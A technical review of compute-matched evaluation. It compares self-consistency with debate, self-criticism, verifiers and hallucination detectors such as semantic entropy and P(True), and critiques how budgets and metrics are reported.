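Some methods stop early on easy items and use more compute on hard ones. Researchers usually measure such a method's average compute over the test set and compare it with the baseline at that average. Ciosek and colleagues do this for a version of semantic entropy that draws more samples when its estimate is uncertain. *NeuReasoner* (2026) does the same for a reasoning method that makes 11 to 39 calls per decision, matching the average on each task. A shared upper limit is not enough, because one method may use all of it and another very little. *BOSS* therefore reports both the limit and the tokens each method used.

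When a baseline matches only the method's average number of calls, the method may lead because it uses each call better or because it gives more calls to the items that need them. A second baseline can separate these explanations by making as many calls on each item as the method did. If the method still leads, the reason is how it uses its calls. If the lead disappears, it came from how the method divided calls among items, and a plain judge with a similar stopping rule might do as well.

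To simulate a stopping rule, the researcher has to draw random orderings of the pool instead of random subsets, because the stopping point depends on the order of the replies. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes one such rule, ReASC, which accepts the first answer if the model is confident enough and otherwise samples until one answer has enough support.

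### Seven reasoning methods at equal cost

Mirzaei's experiment tested methods for solving maths problems, not detectors. But several of them ask a model to check answers, which is also what a judge does. Each method tries to get more correct answers from an unchanged model:

- Chain of thought writes one step-by-step solution at temperature zero.
- Plan-and-Solve asks for a plan first.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite its solution three times.
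- Reflexion asks the model whether its answer is correct. If the model says no, it writes a reflection and tries again, up to three times.
- Forced Reflexion, Mirzaei's own variant, always performs all three rounds.
- Best-of-8 writes eight solutions and asks the model to pick one.
- Debate has three copies of the model revise their solutions over two rounds after reading one another's, then takes a vote.

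The baseline was self-consistency, with solutions sampled at temperature 0.7. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each answered 150 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei ran all seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, making 36 comparisons across the two datasets. He measured each method's budget in generated tokens, including every critique, reflection and message between debaters.

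The table gives each method's accuracy minus self-consistency's accuracy at the same budget, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is still statistically significant after correcting for testing several methods in the same setting.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
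| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method was significantly better than self-consistency. Ten results were significantly worse, all for Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or Best-of-8, and those three methods scored below the baseline in all 18 of their comparisons. Debate also scored lower each time, but never significantly. With 150 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about five or six points, so the results without an asterisk do not show that a method equals the baseline.

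On GSM8K, Self-Refine with the smallest model answered 72.0 percent of the questions correctly and wrote 1,784 tokens per question. A single sampled solution, the usual comparison, was correct 70.1 percent of the time, so Self-Refine seems to add 1.9 points. But about six sampled solutions use as many tokens as Self-Refine, and their majority vote was correct 78.3 percent of the time. The plain chain of thought also reached 72.0 percent, with only 292 tokens, so the rounds of criticism did not improve on its accuracy.

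The chain-of-thought row also checks the effect of temperature, since it compares one solution at temperature zero with one at 0.7 on nearly the same budget. The difference was small in most settings but reached 5.7 points for the 3B model on MATH-500. Temperature probably also explains Plan-and-Solve's 4.9-point lead in that setting, since Plan-and-Solve scored slightly lower than plain chain of thought.

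Reflexion was effectively a single chain of thought on the smallest model, where it appears to do well. The model labeled its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so Reflexion always stopped without reflecting. On the 3B model, it stopped immediately on 77 percent of the GSM8K questions and 31 percent of the MATH-500 questions. Wording the correctness question differently might have triggered more retries. When Mirzaei forced the retries, GSM8K accuracy on the smallest model fell from 3.9 points above the baseline to 5.0 points below it. Mirzaei concludes that evaluations of adaptive methods should report how often the adaptive part runs. For a detector that calls a second judge only when the first gives an uncertain verdict, this would mean reporting how often the second judge ran.

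Counting the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes makes Best-of-8 look worse. The model rereads all eight solutions to pick one, so the method reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it writes, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for self-consistency. Counting total tokens increases the deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3B model on MATH-500, and from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the 1.5B model on GSM8K. Mirzaei did not store the prompts needed to repeat the calculation for Self-Refine, Reflexion or debate, but all three reread earlier text, so counting the tokens they read would also make them look worse.

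The treatment of unfinished answers matters more. Each call could write at most 1,024 tokens, and some MATH-500 solutions reached this limit before giving an answer and were counted as wrong. A vote can still be right when a few answers are missing, but a method that ends with a single solution fails if that solution is cut off. Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the questions where every method and every baseline sample gave a readable answer. Plan-and-Solve's lead on the 3B model grew to 8.5 points, and Best-of-8 on the 7B model went from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 above it. Both leads were significant. But these subsets contain only 101 and 109 of the 150 questions and exclude the longest and hardest, so neither analysis is clearly the right one. The finding that no method beats the baseline depends partly on how one treats unfinished answers.

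The models are also small, and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that, on maths problems with checkable answers, small models usually gain more from another attempt than from reviewing their own work. It doesn't show how well current frontier models judge answers.

### The same samples, chosen in two ways

Two methods with the same budget may still differ in prompts, temperature and the samples they draw. Best-of-8 allows a stricter test because the baseline can reuse the same samples. Mirzaei took the eight solutions that the model had chosen from and kept the most frequent answer instead. Only the last step changed, and the baseline used eight calls rather than nine.

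| Setting | Accuracy when the model picks | Accuracy of the majority vote | Questions on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 of 150 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 of 150 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 of 150 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 of 150 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 of 150 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 of 150 |

The vote was significantly better in all four settings with the smaller models, but not for the 7B model. The questions where the two choices differed give little evidence that the gap reverses as models get larger, at least up to this size. When exactly one of the two choices was correct, it was the 7B model's choice only 20 percent of the time on GSM8K and 33 percent on MATH-500. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. These percentages come from few questions,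 so a larger model could easily behave differently.

The prompt may explain part of the result. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time, which suggests it chose by position more than by quality. Asking it to score each solution separately might work better.

An error in Mirzaei's first analysis hid this difference. The code ignored the model's choice and scored Best-of-8 by majority vote, so the method seemed to match or slightly beat the baseline. Mirzaei noticed the error only after calculating the accuracy of the model's choices separately.

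The same test works for any detector that draws samples and then applies a complicated rule to them. The researcher keeps the samples and replaces the rule with a simple one. The lexical baseline of Mittal and Mittal is a good control for whether entailment checks help, because it uses the same five answers as semantic entropy without those checks. It is a poor example of a detector without sampling, since it needs those five answers.

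### A matched baseline for a detector

Suppose a team wants to know whether ten sceptical questions about an answer improve detection. It writes one plain judge prompt, such as a request for the probability that the answer is false, and runs it 20 or more times per answer on the same model. The baseline's score at budget n is the average of n replies. The team then calculates AUROC at each budget with the same labels as for the detector.

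The right number of baseline runs may depend on the length of the detector's questions as well as how many it asks. Suppose the ten-question detector has an AUROC of 0.87, and the plain judge has the AUROCs from the earlier averaging example, 0.736 for one run and 0.884 for ten. The sceptical questions are longer than the plain prompt, so ten of them cost as much as 12 judge runs, which would give the plain judge an AUROC of 0.890. The detector is therefore 13 points better than a single judge run but two points worse than the baseline at equal cost. The plain judge needs only seven runs to reach 0.87, so the sceptical questions cost more for the same AUROC.

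The detector asks ten different questions, so it can run at temperature zero. The baseline repeats a single prompt and needs a non-zero temperature, or its replies would be nearly identical. To check whether the temperature itself matters, the team compares one judge run at temperature zero with the average result of single runs at the baseline's temperature. If results are much worse at the higher temperature, the team should try a lower one for the baseline or run the detector at the higher one too.

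The *NeuReasoner* comparison shows why this check is necessary. Its tasks come from CogBench, a set of tests modelled on psychology experiments, where 0 is random behaviour, 1 is human performance, and higher scores are possible. On five of the six tasks, self-consistency at temperature 0.7 did worse than a single call at temperature zero, even though it used 16 to 39 calls. On one task it scored 0.08, while the single call scored 1.97. Either the temperature or the voting may have caused this, and testing a single call at 0.7 would have helped to show which. *NeuReasoner* scored higher than both on every task, but its lead over self-consistency exaggerates its advantage on those five. A budget is an upper limit, so the fair baseline is the best plain method that stays within it. The researcher should choose that method on separate data, because choosing it on the test items would favour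 the baseline.

### Objections to matching budgets

Some users cannot run as many calls as the matched budget allows. An engineer whose device has time for one pass needs to know which detector is best at one pass, and a comparison at ten calls may give the wrong answer. For example, a detector with little sampling noise gains little from repeated runs, so it could beat a judge at one call and lose to it at ten. The curve of performance against number of calls solves this problem because it includes one call. It also shows users who can pay for more calls what performance they would get.

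The baseline may also stop improving. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a rough estimate of when this happens for majority voting. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the next has p₂, the vote reliably identifies the leader after at most about

4 / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples. A gap of 0.5 needs no more than 16 samples and a gap of 0.2 no more than 100. Beyond that point, further votes on the question change almost nothing. In the evolutionary search experiments, the last doubling of the baseline's samples improved its score by less than 0.5 percent on three tasks and by 1.4 and 3.6 percent on the other two, while evolution was still improving. Oved and colleagues therefore regard the measured advantages of evolution as lower bounds.

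A matched comparison can be unfair in either direction when the baseline stops improving with more samples. Too small a budget misses later gains from the new method. With a budget far past the point where the baseline flattens, most of the baseline's share is wasted, and the money might be better spent on one call to a stronger model. Plotting performance against budget at least shows where the flattening begins.

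The curve can also show how many samples each method needs to reach the same score. Marina and colleagues make this comparison for a small ranking model that chooses among sampled answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, the ranker needed five samples to match the accuracy of self-consistency with 13, or 62 percent fewer. With 18 samples, it beat self-consistency with 99. The exact saving can't be calculated in that case because self-consistency never reached the same score within its pool of samples.

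Training compute is harder to place on the curve. The ranker of Marina and colleagues has to learn from questions with known answers, while self-consistency needs no training. Counting all the training compute against each item would be unfair, but so would leaving it out. If training takes T passes and each use saves s passes compared with the baseline, the detector makes up for its training after T/s uses. For example, *HalluSAE* lists its detector at 2.3 passes per answer and SelfCheckGPT with ten samples at 10. If training took as much compute as 100,000 passes, the trained detector would use less compute in total after about 13,000 answers. A busy service might check that many in a day, but a small research project might never do so. The detector may also need retraining when the underlying model changes.

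Another objection, from Mirzaei, is that majority voting needs answers that can be checked for equality, and summaries and essays rarely match. On such tasks, self-consistency may not be available as a baseline, and criticism and rewriting might do better against the remaining alternatives. This matters less for detectors, because a judge can give any text a numerical score, and scores can be averaged.

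Most of these objections are therefore reasons to report a full curve across budgets instead of a single matched budget, and many published cost plots don't provide one. *HalluScan* reports an AUROC of 0.688 for semantic entropy at five passes and 0.584 for the entailment classifier at zero. An engineer with a budget of two or three passes cannot tell from these points which detector to use. The five stored answers per question would be enough to calculate the missing points.

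## Debate, critique and verification against repeated sampling

Several research groups have compared debate, self-criticism or verification with repeated sampling at the same budget. Most, like Mirzaei, tested question answering, with self-consistency as the baseline, and only a few tested detection. The question-answering experiments are better controlled, but their results may not hold for detectors.

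### The early comparisons

Du and colleagues (2023) compared a debate among three copies of a model with a vote over three independent answers. But three copies that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran the debate with the same prompts on GPT-3.5 and gave self-consistency, which votes over independent answers, an equal number of responses. They used all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, whereas the original experiment used 100.

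| Responses per question | Accuracy of self-consistency | Accuracy of debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (single answer) | – |
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate scores less than a point higher than three independent answers and more than five points lower than nine. The second round of debate didn't help, while three more independent answers added 2.9 points.

Huang and colleagues also tested self-criticism, in which a model reviews its answer and tries again. Two rounds lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9 to 74.7 percent. Earlier papers reported large gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3 percent. The model could sometimes fix a wrong answer, but self-criticism didn't help on its own because the model couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

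Another published gain came from a weak starting prompt. Self-criticism had raised the score from 44 to 67 percent on a task that requires text to include a list of given concepts, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, one call scored 81.8 percent, and self-criticism with seven calls lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

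*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to seven strategies, five datasets and five models, including GPT-4. Each strategy could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency usually beat debate and Reflexion on four of the datasets and matched them on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Each debate had six agents, so the first six calls were identical to self-consistency. The agents then read one another's answers, and their answers became less varied with each round. Independent samples stayed varied, which gave the correct answer more chances to win the vote.

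There were exceptions. On HotpotQA, voting over solutions that began with a plan beat voting over solutions without one. Tree-of-thoughts explores partial solutions and drops those the model rates as unpromising. On a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, it did far better than self-consistency with GPT-4 but far worse with GPT-3.5. This search helps only if the model can recognise a promising partial solution, and GPT-3.5 apparently could not.

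### Debate among small models

The largest recent test, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), covered 23 open models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer, on 100 questions from each of four tasks. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
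|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks where models had room to improve. Compared with nine independent answers, debate had no lead on GSM8K or MMLU and scored significantly lower on CommonsenseQA, by 2.3 points. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because its agents reread one another's answers, so matching total tokens would have given the baseline more samples.

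Debate between the agents fixed more errors than it caused. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 percent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from the first exchange. However, asking the same model again worked at least as well and cost less.

A context limit nearly made debate look weaker than it was. Debate transcripts grow each round, and for five models that reason at length they filled the available context, so the agents returned empty answers that were marked wrong. In the comparison that also matched sampling temperatures, debate trailed by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected cases with a larger context, and by 0.06 points afterwards. Evaluations of debate between long-reasoning models need to check for empty answers caused by a full context before attributing poor results to debate itself.

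Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether reading other agents' reasoning helps. They ran teams of ten copies of the same model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for three rounds. In one control, each agent got the same request to revise its answer but saw only its own earlier reply. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as this control and had equal or lower accuracy. Agents in debate gave up their own answers for the most common one at rates of up to 85.5 percent. This conformity was high even when each agent saw only two others.

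### Paying for a verifier

Instead of a debate, a model can write several solutions and use a verifier to pick one. A verifier is a detector, so this approach tests whether using compute for detection leads to more correct answers than using it for further attempts. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers that write out their reasoning before judging a solution. They sampled several judgments per solution, averaged the scores and chose the highest-scoring solution.

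They measured the compute for S solutions with V verifications each as

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution. For their trained verifiers λ was 2, so checking one solution 32 times cost as much as writing 64 more. Earlier papers had compared verification and self-consistency at the same number of solutions, which with these settings would give the verifier 65 times the compute.

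The table shows how much more compute verification needed than self-consistency to match its score and to exceed it. "Trained" verifiers had learned from checked examples of verification, while "prompted" ones had not.

| Model and verifier | Problems | Compute to match | Compute for the gain shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
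| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions. Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions on MATH, so the verifier improved on it only when further samples added almost nothing. The gains were largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30 percent on the hardest level of MATH. If a model rarely finds the right answer, a majority vote will discard it, but a good verifier can still pick it out. The trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the prompted one to reach the same score.

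The exact multiples warrant some caution because the experiments used only 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA, and 2.5 percent of the GPQA set is fewer than two problems. The compute formula also uses the maximum lengths of solutions and verifications, and it favours the verifier by leaving out the compute needed to read each solution before judging it.

Singhi and colleagues estimated how best to divide a compute budget C between generating solutions and verifying them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57, and the best number of verifications per solution grew as C^0.39. With 16 times the compute, the best split would therefore have about five times as many solutions and about three times as many verifications of each.

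### Results that favour debate

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, had GPT-4o infer unstated attributes of products, such as the shape of a necklace, from a picture and a title. Accuracy on 1,610 products was 85.68 percent with one call, 86.69 percent with a majority vote over ten calls, and 87.91 percent with a five-round debate between two copies of the model. The vote and the debate both used ten calls, so debate seems to be more accurate by 1.2 points.

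Most of that lead comes from how the paper calculates the debate score. The 87.91 percent combines the best result in each product category from debates of different lengths. The footwear score, for example, comes from a two-round debate and the home goods score from a three-round one. Another table lists 86.83 percent for the five-round debate, whose category scores average about 87.2 percent. The true lead at ten calls is therefore between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

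The two-round version supports debate better, scoring 87.42 percent with only four calls. Four calls probably cost less than ten, even with longer prompts. But Huang and Caragea compared several debate lengths on the test items, and the 0.7-point lead over the vote amounts to about 12 products. A two-round debate chosen in advance and tested on new products would be more convincing.

*Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports a clearer win. It adds a memory of past experience and estimates of each agent's confidence to a debate with three agents and three rounds. On all three models tested, this debate had higher average accuracy than self-consistency with nine samples, the strongest of the three sample sizes tried. The two methods use the same number of calls but different numbers of tokens, and standard self-consistency has no such memory. Comparing the debate with a vote over nine answers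 that could all use the memory would show how much the debate itself added.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence in favour of multi-agent methods. It tests 34 configurations of self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer in parallel and further calls merge their answers. On two reasoning benchmarks, self-consistency levelled off earlier, while the multi-agent methods kept improving, particularly on harder tasks. Mixture-of-agents was most efficient with more parallel answers than merging steps, so most of its budget still went to independent attempts.

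The study's largest gain, 7.1 points on MMLU-Pro, came from comparing a single chain of thought with methods that used 20 times as much compute. It therefore does not show a lead over self-consistency at the same budget. The evidence for multi-agent methods is instead that they continue to improve after voting stops improving.

### When the extra structure pays

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that when copies of one model debate under a fixed token budget, an agent that reads m tokens from each of n − 1 others has (n − 1)m fewer tokens for its own reasoning. If longer reasoning improves accuracy, self-consistency does at least as well as debate at the same budget, unless the other agents' messages allow a higher maximum accuracy than reasoning alone.

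Tran and Kiela (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. An agent's summary of a problem cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A single agent that makes full use of that material should therefore do at least as well with the same number of reasoning tokens. They also predict that several agents become competitive when a single agent uses a long context poorly, or when the multi-agent system uses more compute.

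New information from a tool, a document or a memory has to improve results enough to justify the budget spent obtaining it. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, gave models up to two dollars or 50 calls for each of 216 programming contest problems. A coding agent could run and debug its programs, which a single call could not, but independent calls still solved more problems at the same cost and at the same number of calls.

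Their rule for choosing between methods follows from the chance that every attempt fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p)/c.

Suppose a single call solves a problem 10 percent of the time and costs five cents, while an agent solves it 60 percent of the time and costs a dollar. The agent succeeds more often per attempt, but 20 calls also cost a dollar and have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that there is a way to identify a correct solution. Dong and Shigida used the contest's automatic judge to do this. Without such a judge, the team would need a detector to find a working program among the 20.

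Different models can supply information that copies of one model lack, but they don't have to debate to do so. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average, and 0.93 lower on a second set of questions. Through debate, some teams of weaker models beat their best member by more than ten points, but voting produced even larger gains. Only one kind of team, with four models and a second copy of the weakest, significantly beat the vote, by 2.8 points on MMLU.

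A mixed-model debate differs from repeated sampling of one model in both the method and the models used. An improvement can be credited to the debate only if the baseline samples from the same mixture of models.

An average can also hide questions where debate helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate slightly beat voting overall, with many wins and losses cancelling out. A system that could predict the wins would avoid most of the computation needed to debate every question. The paper tried to predict them from a few initial votes, but this identified questions where debate was safe, not ones where it was useful.

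### Error detection

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case for debate as a detector. The study tested whether models could find errors in GPT-4's responses to three types of task, with 140 responses per type. In its collaborative debate, two models first judge a response separately. If they disagree, each tries to supply evidence that the other missed, supports its claims with quotations and names a weakness in its own argument. A judge, which is the same model as one of the debaters, then decides.

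Chen and colleagues compared this with competitive debate, where each model tries to win, and with consensus-seeking debate, where the models try to agree. Competitive debaters often made overconfident or invented claims, while consensus-seeking ones dropped useful disagreements.

The main measure was F2, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that contain errors) with recall and gives recall more weight. Over ten runs, collaborative debate between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83.5, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o mini alone and 77.3 for Llama alone. Debate also beat 14 sampled verdicts from either model, which used about the same number of tokens. A vote over repeated verdicts from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. These comparisons control for both budget and choice of models, which few studies of debate do.

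Two copies of GPT-4o mini scored 80.9 in a collaborative debate, lower than the 82.2 one copy scored alone. Any benefit from debate therefore seems to depend on using different models, as the theory suggests.

F2 is a poor measure here because a method can raise it just by flagging more responses. About 62 percent of the responses contain errors, so a detector that flags them all without examining any has an F2 of about 89. That is higher than the average F2 of any of the paper's debates on these responses.

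The published scores allow a direct check, because F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and F2 together determine recall:

3/recall = 5/F2 − 2/F1.

The table applies this formula to the paper's temperature-zero results for two of the tasks, writing maths problems and deciding whether questions are answerable. The two tasks together have 174 responses with errors and 106 without. The last column is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which would be zero for random flagging.

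| Detector | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 153 (88%) | 83 (78%) | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 148 (85%) | 77 (73%) | 12 |
| Vote of these two | 150 (86%) | 82 (77%) | 9 |
| Competitive debate of these two | 88 (51%) | 40 (38%) | 13 |
| Consensus-seeking debate of these two | 160 (92%) | 87 (82%) | 10 |
| Collaborative debate of these two | 165 (95%) | 90 (85%) | 10 |
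| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 121 (70%) | 32 (30%) | 39 |
| Collaborative debate of Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 | 152 (87%) | 63 (59%) | 28 |

The debates in rows four to six use GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the last row uses Llama. With GPT-4o mini and Llama, every method separates faulty from sound responses poorly, and the differences between methods are within sampling error. Collaborative debate has the highest F2 because it flags nearly every response. Competitive debate has by far the lowest, mainly because it flags far fewer.

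DeepSeek-R1 alone separates the two groups better than its debate with Llama does, even though the debate has the higher F2. The difference between the two rates depends on the threshold, so it can't prove that one detector is better in general. But the results don't show that debate improves detection at a given false positive rate, and a single judge with a lower threshold might have achieved the same F2. Comparing AUROC, or recall at equal false positive rates, would show whether debate helps.

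Two other studies suggest that combining judges adds little when one of them is strong. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that decide whether an answer is correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time. The best of ten three-judge juries reached 89.61 percent with three times as many calls. No debate beat its strongest member. The top judges mostly made the same mistakes, so neither voting nor discussion could remove them. The paper tested only one form of debate and notes that others may behave differently.

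*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges that grade work against written criteria. In its main comparison, the median of three language models' grades never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The comparison favours the single judge because the researchers selected it using the same data. A team without labelled examples wouldn't know which judge to choose, so it might still prefer the median to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

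### From answering questions to judging them

The question-answering results only partly carry over to detection. Self-consistency is strong on maths problems because wrong answers tend to differ while right answers agree, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. A judge that returns only "faulty" or "sound" lacks this advantage, since all its wrong verdicts on an item are the same. The example from Gui and colleagues showed that a majority vote does far worse when the wrong answers agree.

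Repeated sampling may therefore be an easier baseline to beat in detection than in maths, at least when the verdicts are combined by majority vote. Averaging graded scores from the same calls would make the baseline stronger. But debate is prone to the same shared mistakes, and the judge experiments give little sign that discussion corrects them.

Sampling different models has better support. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review from each of two models, without debate, found more errors than two reviews from one model. To test whether debate adds anything, researchers could average enough independent scores from two such models to match the number of tokens used in a debate between them, then compare the AUROC of the two methods on the same items.

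## Hallucination detectors as the number of samples changes

The accuracy of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy depends on how many sampled answers they compare. The original experiments used 20 samples for SelfCheckGPT and 10 for semantic entropy, but later papers that use these detectors as baselines often draw only three or five. Drawing fewer samples saves computation but can change which detector is most accurate.

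### Semantic entropy from one sample to nine

Ciosek and colleagues measured semantic entropy at every budget from one to ten samples. They tested 12 combinations of three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B) and four sets of questions. For each combination, they stored 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions and tested the detectors on 800 of those questions. They sampled the stored answers at a temperature of 1.0 and the answer under test from the same model at 0.1.

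The table gives AUROC for Mistral on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The weighted versions of semantic entropy use the answers' probabilities instead of counts, and length normalisation stops long answers from getting tiny weights.

| Detector | 1 sample | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-likelihood | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| P(True) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
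| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.500 | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.736 | 0.752 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted and length-normalised | 0.500 | 0.654 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.777 |
| Semantic entropy, Bayesian estimate | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |

P(True) scores highest with one or two samples. Discrete semantic entropy reaches 0.718 with three samples, still slightly below P(True), and is three points ahead with five. A paper would therefore recommend a different detector if it fixed the budget at five samples instead of two.

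With one sample, the AUROC is 0.500 by definition, because a single answer forms a single group, so the entropy is zero for every question and every comparison is a tie. With two samples, the discrete version can take only two values, one for agreement and one for disagreement. Its AUROC of 0.647 means the two samples disagreed 29 percentage points more often when the tested answer was wrong than when it was right. Five samples allow seven values and ten allow about 40, so part of the early gain comes from having fewer ties.

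Probabilities also break ties, which probably explains why the weighted version beats the discrete one at two samples, 0.700 to 0.647. At five samples, the discrete version leads, 0.762 to 0.728. Both versions calculate the same quantity from the same answers, but which one does better depends on the number of samples.

The other 11 combinations follow a similar pattern. P(True) scores higher than discrete semantic entropy in seven of the 12 combinations at one sample, five at two samples and none at five. This consistency is better evidence than any single row. The published margins of error seem to cover only the choice of stored answers, since P(True)'s is 0.000. If half of the 800 answers were wrong, a standard formula would put the 95 percent margin from the choice of questions at about 0.035 for an AUROC of 0.731, so the three-point lead on Natural Questions could be noise.

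### How many samples P(True) uses

P(True) has the same score in every column because its budget never changed. Ciosek and colleagues say they use the P(True) procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, whose prompt contains ten sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. If Ciosek and colleagues kept that prompt, P(True) used ten samples and one further question in every column, so it is not a one-call baseline that semantic entropy overtakes by using more samples.

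In that case, the columns don't match budgets for P(True) at all. Its lead at two samples would compare eleven calls with two, so it would say little about which detector is better on a small budget. Semantic entropy's lead at five samples would be more impressive than it looks, because semantic entropy would be winning with half as many samples and no labelled examples. (It would still need the entailment checks.)

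On a matched curve for P(True), a budget of *n* would mean *n* sampled answers in the prompt, starting at zero. Running the same prompt repeatedly would add almost nothing, because P(True) uses the probability of "True" instead of a sampled verdict.

Sequence log-likelihood is a clearer example of a low-compute baseline because it needs no extra samples under any interpretation. It beats discrete semantic entropy in four of the 12 combinations when semantic entropy uses two samples, and in none when it uses five. Sequence log-likelihood is thus a serious alternative on some tasks for a user limited to two samples.

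### When a baseline scores below chance

On Llama 2, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.436 and 0.469 on all four sets of questions. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means that the detector tends to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Reversing the detector's scores would raise its AUROC above 0.5.

On Natural Questions with Llama 2, discrete semantic entropy with five samples leads P(True) by 27 points but log-likelihood by only 15. The smaller lead is a better estimate of what semantic entropy adds, because log-likelihood is the stronger baseline here. Researchers need to inspect the P(True) baseline before drawing conclusions from beating it.

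A reversed sign throughout the code is an unlikely cause, because P(True) scored 0.843 for Mistral on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The code might instead read the wrong token for one family of models, or a small model might handle the long prompt poorly. The model might also label nearly every answer true, so that small, meaningless differences in probability would determine the ranking. Printing the probabilities for a few dozen answers would help distinguish these causes. Running the plain version of P(True), without the sampled answers and worked examples, would test whether the long prompt is the cause.

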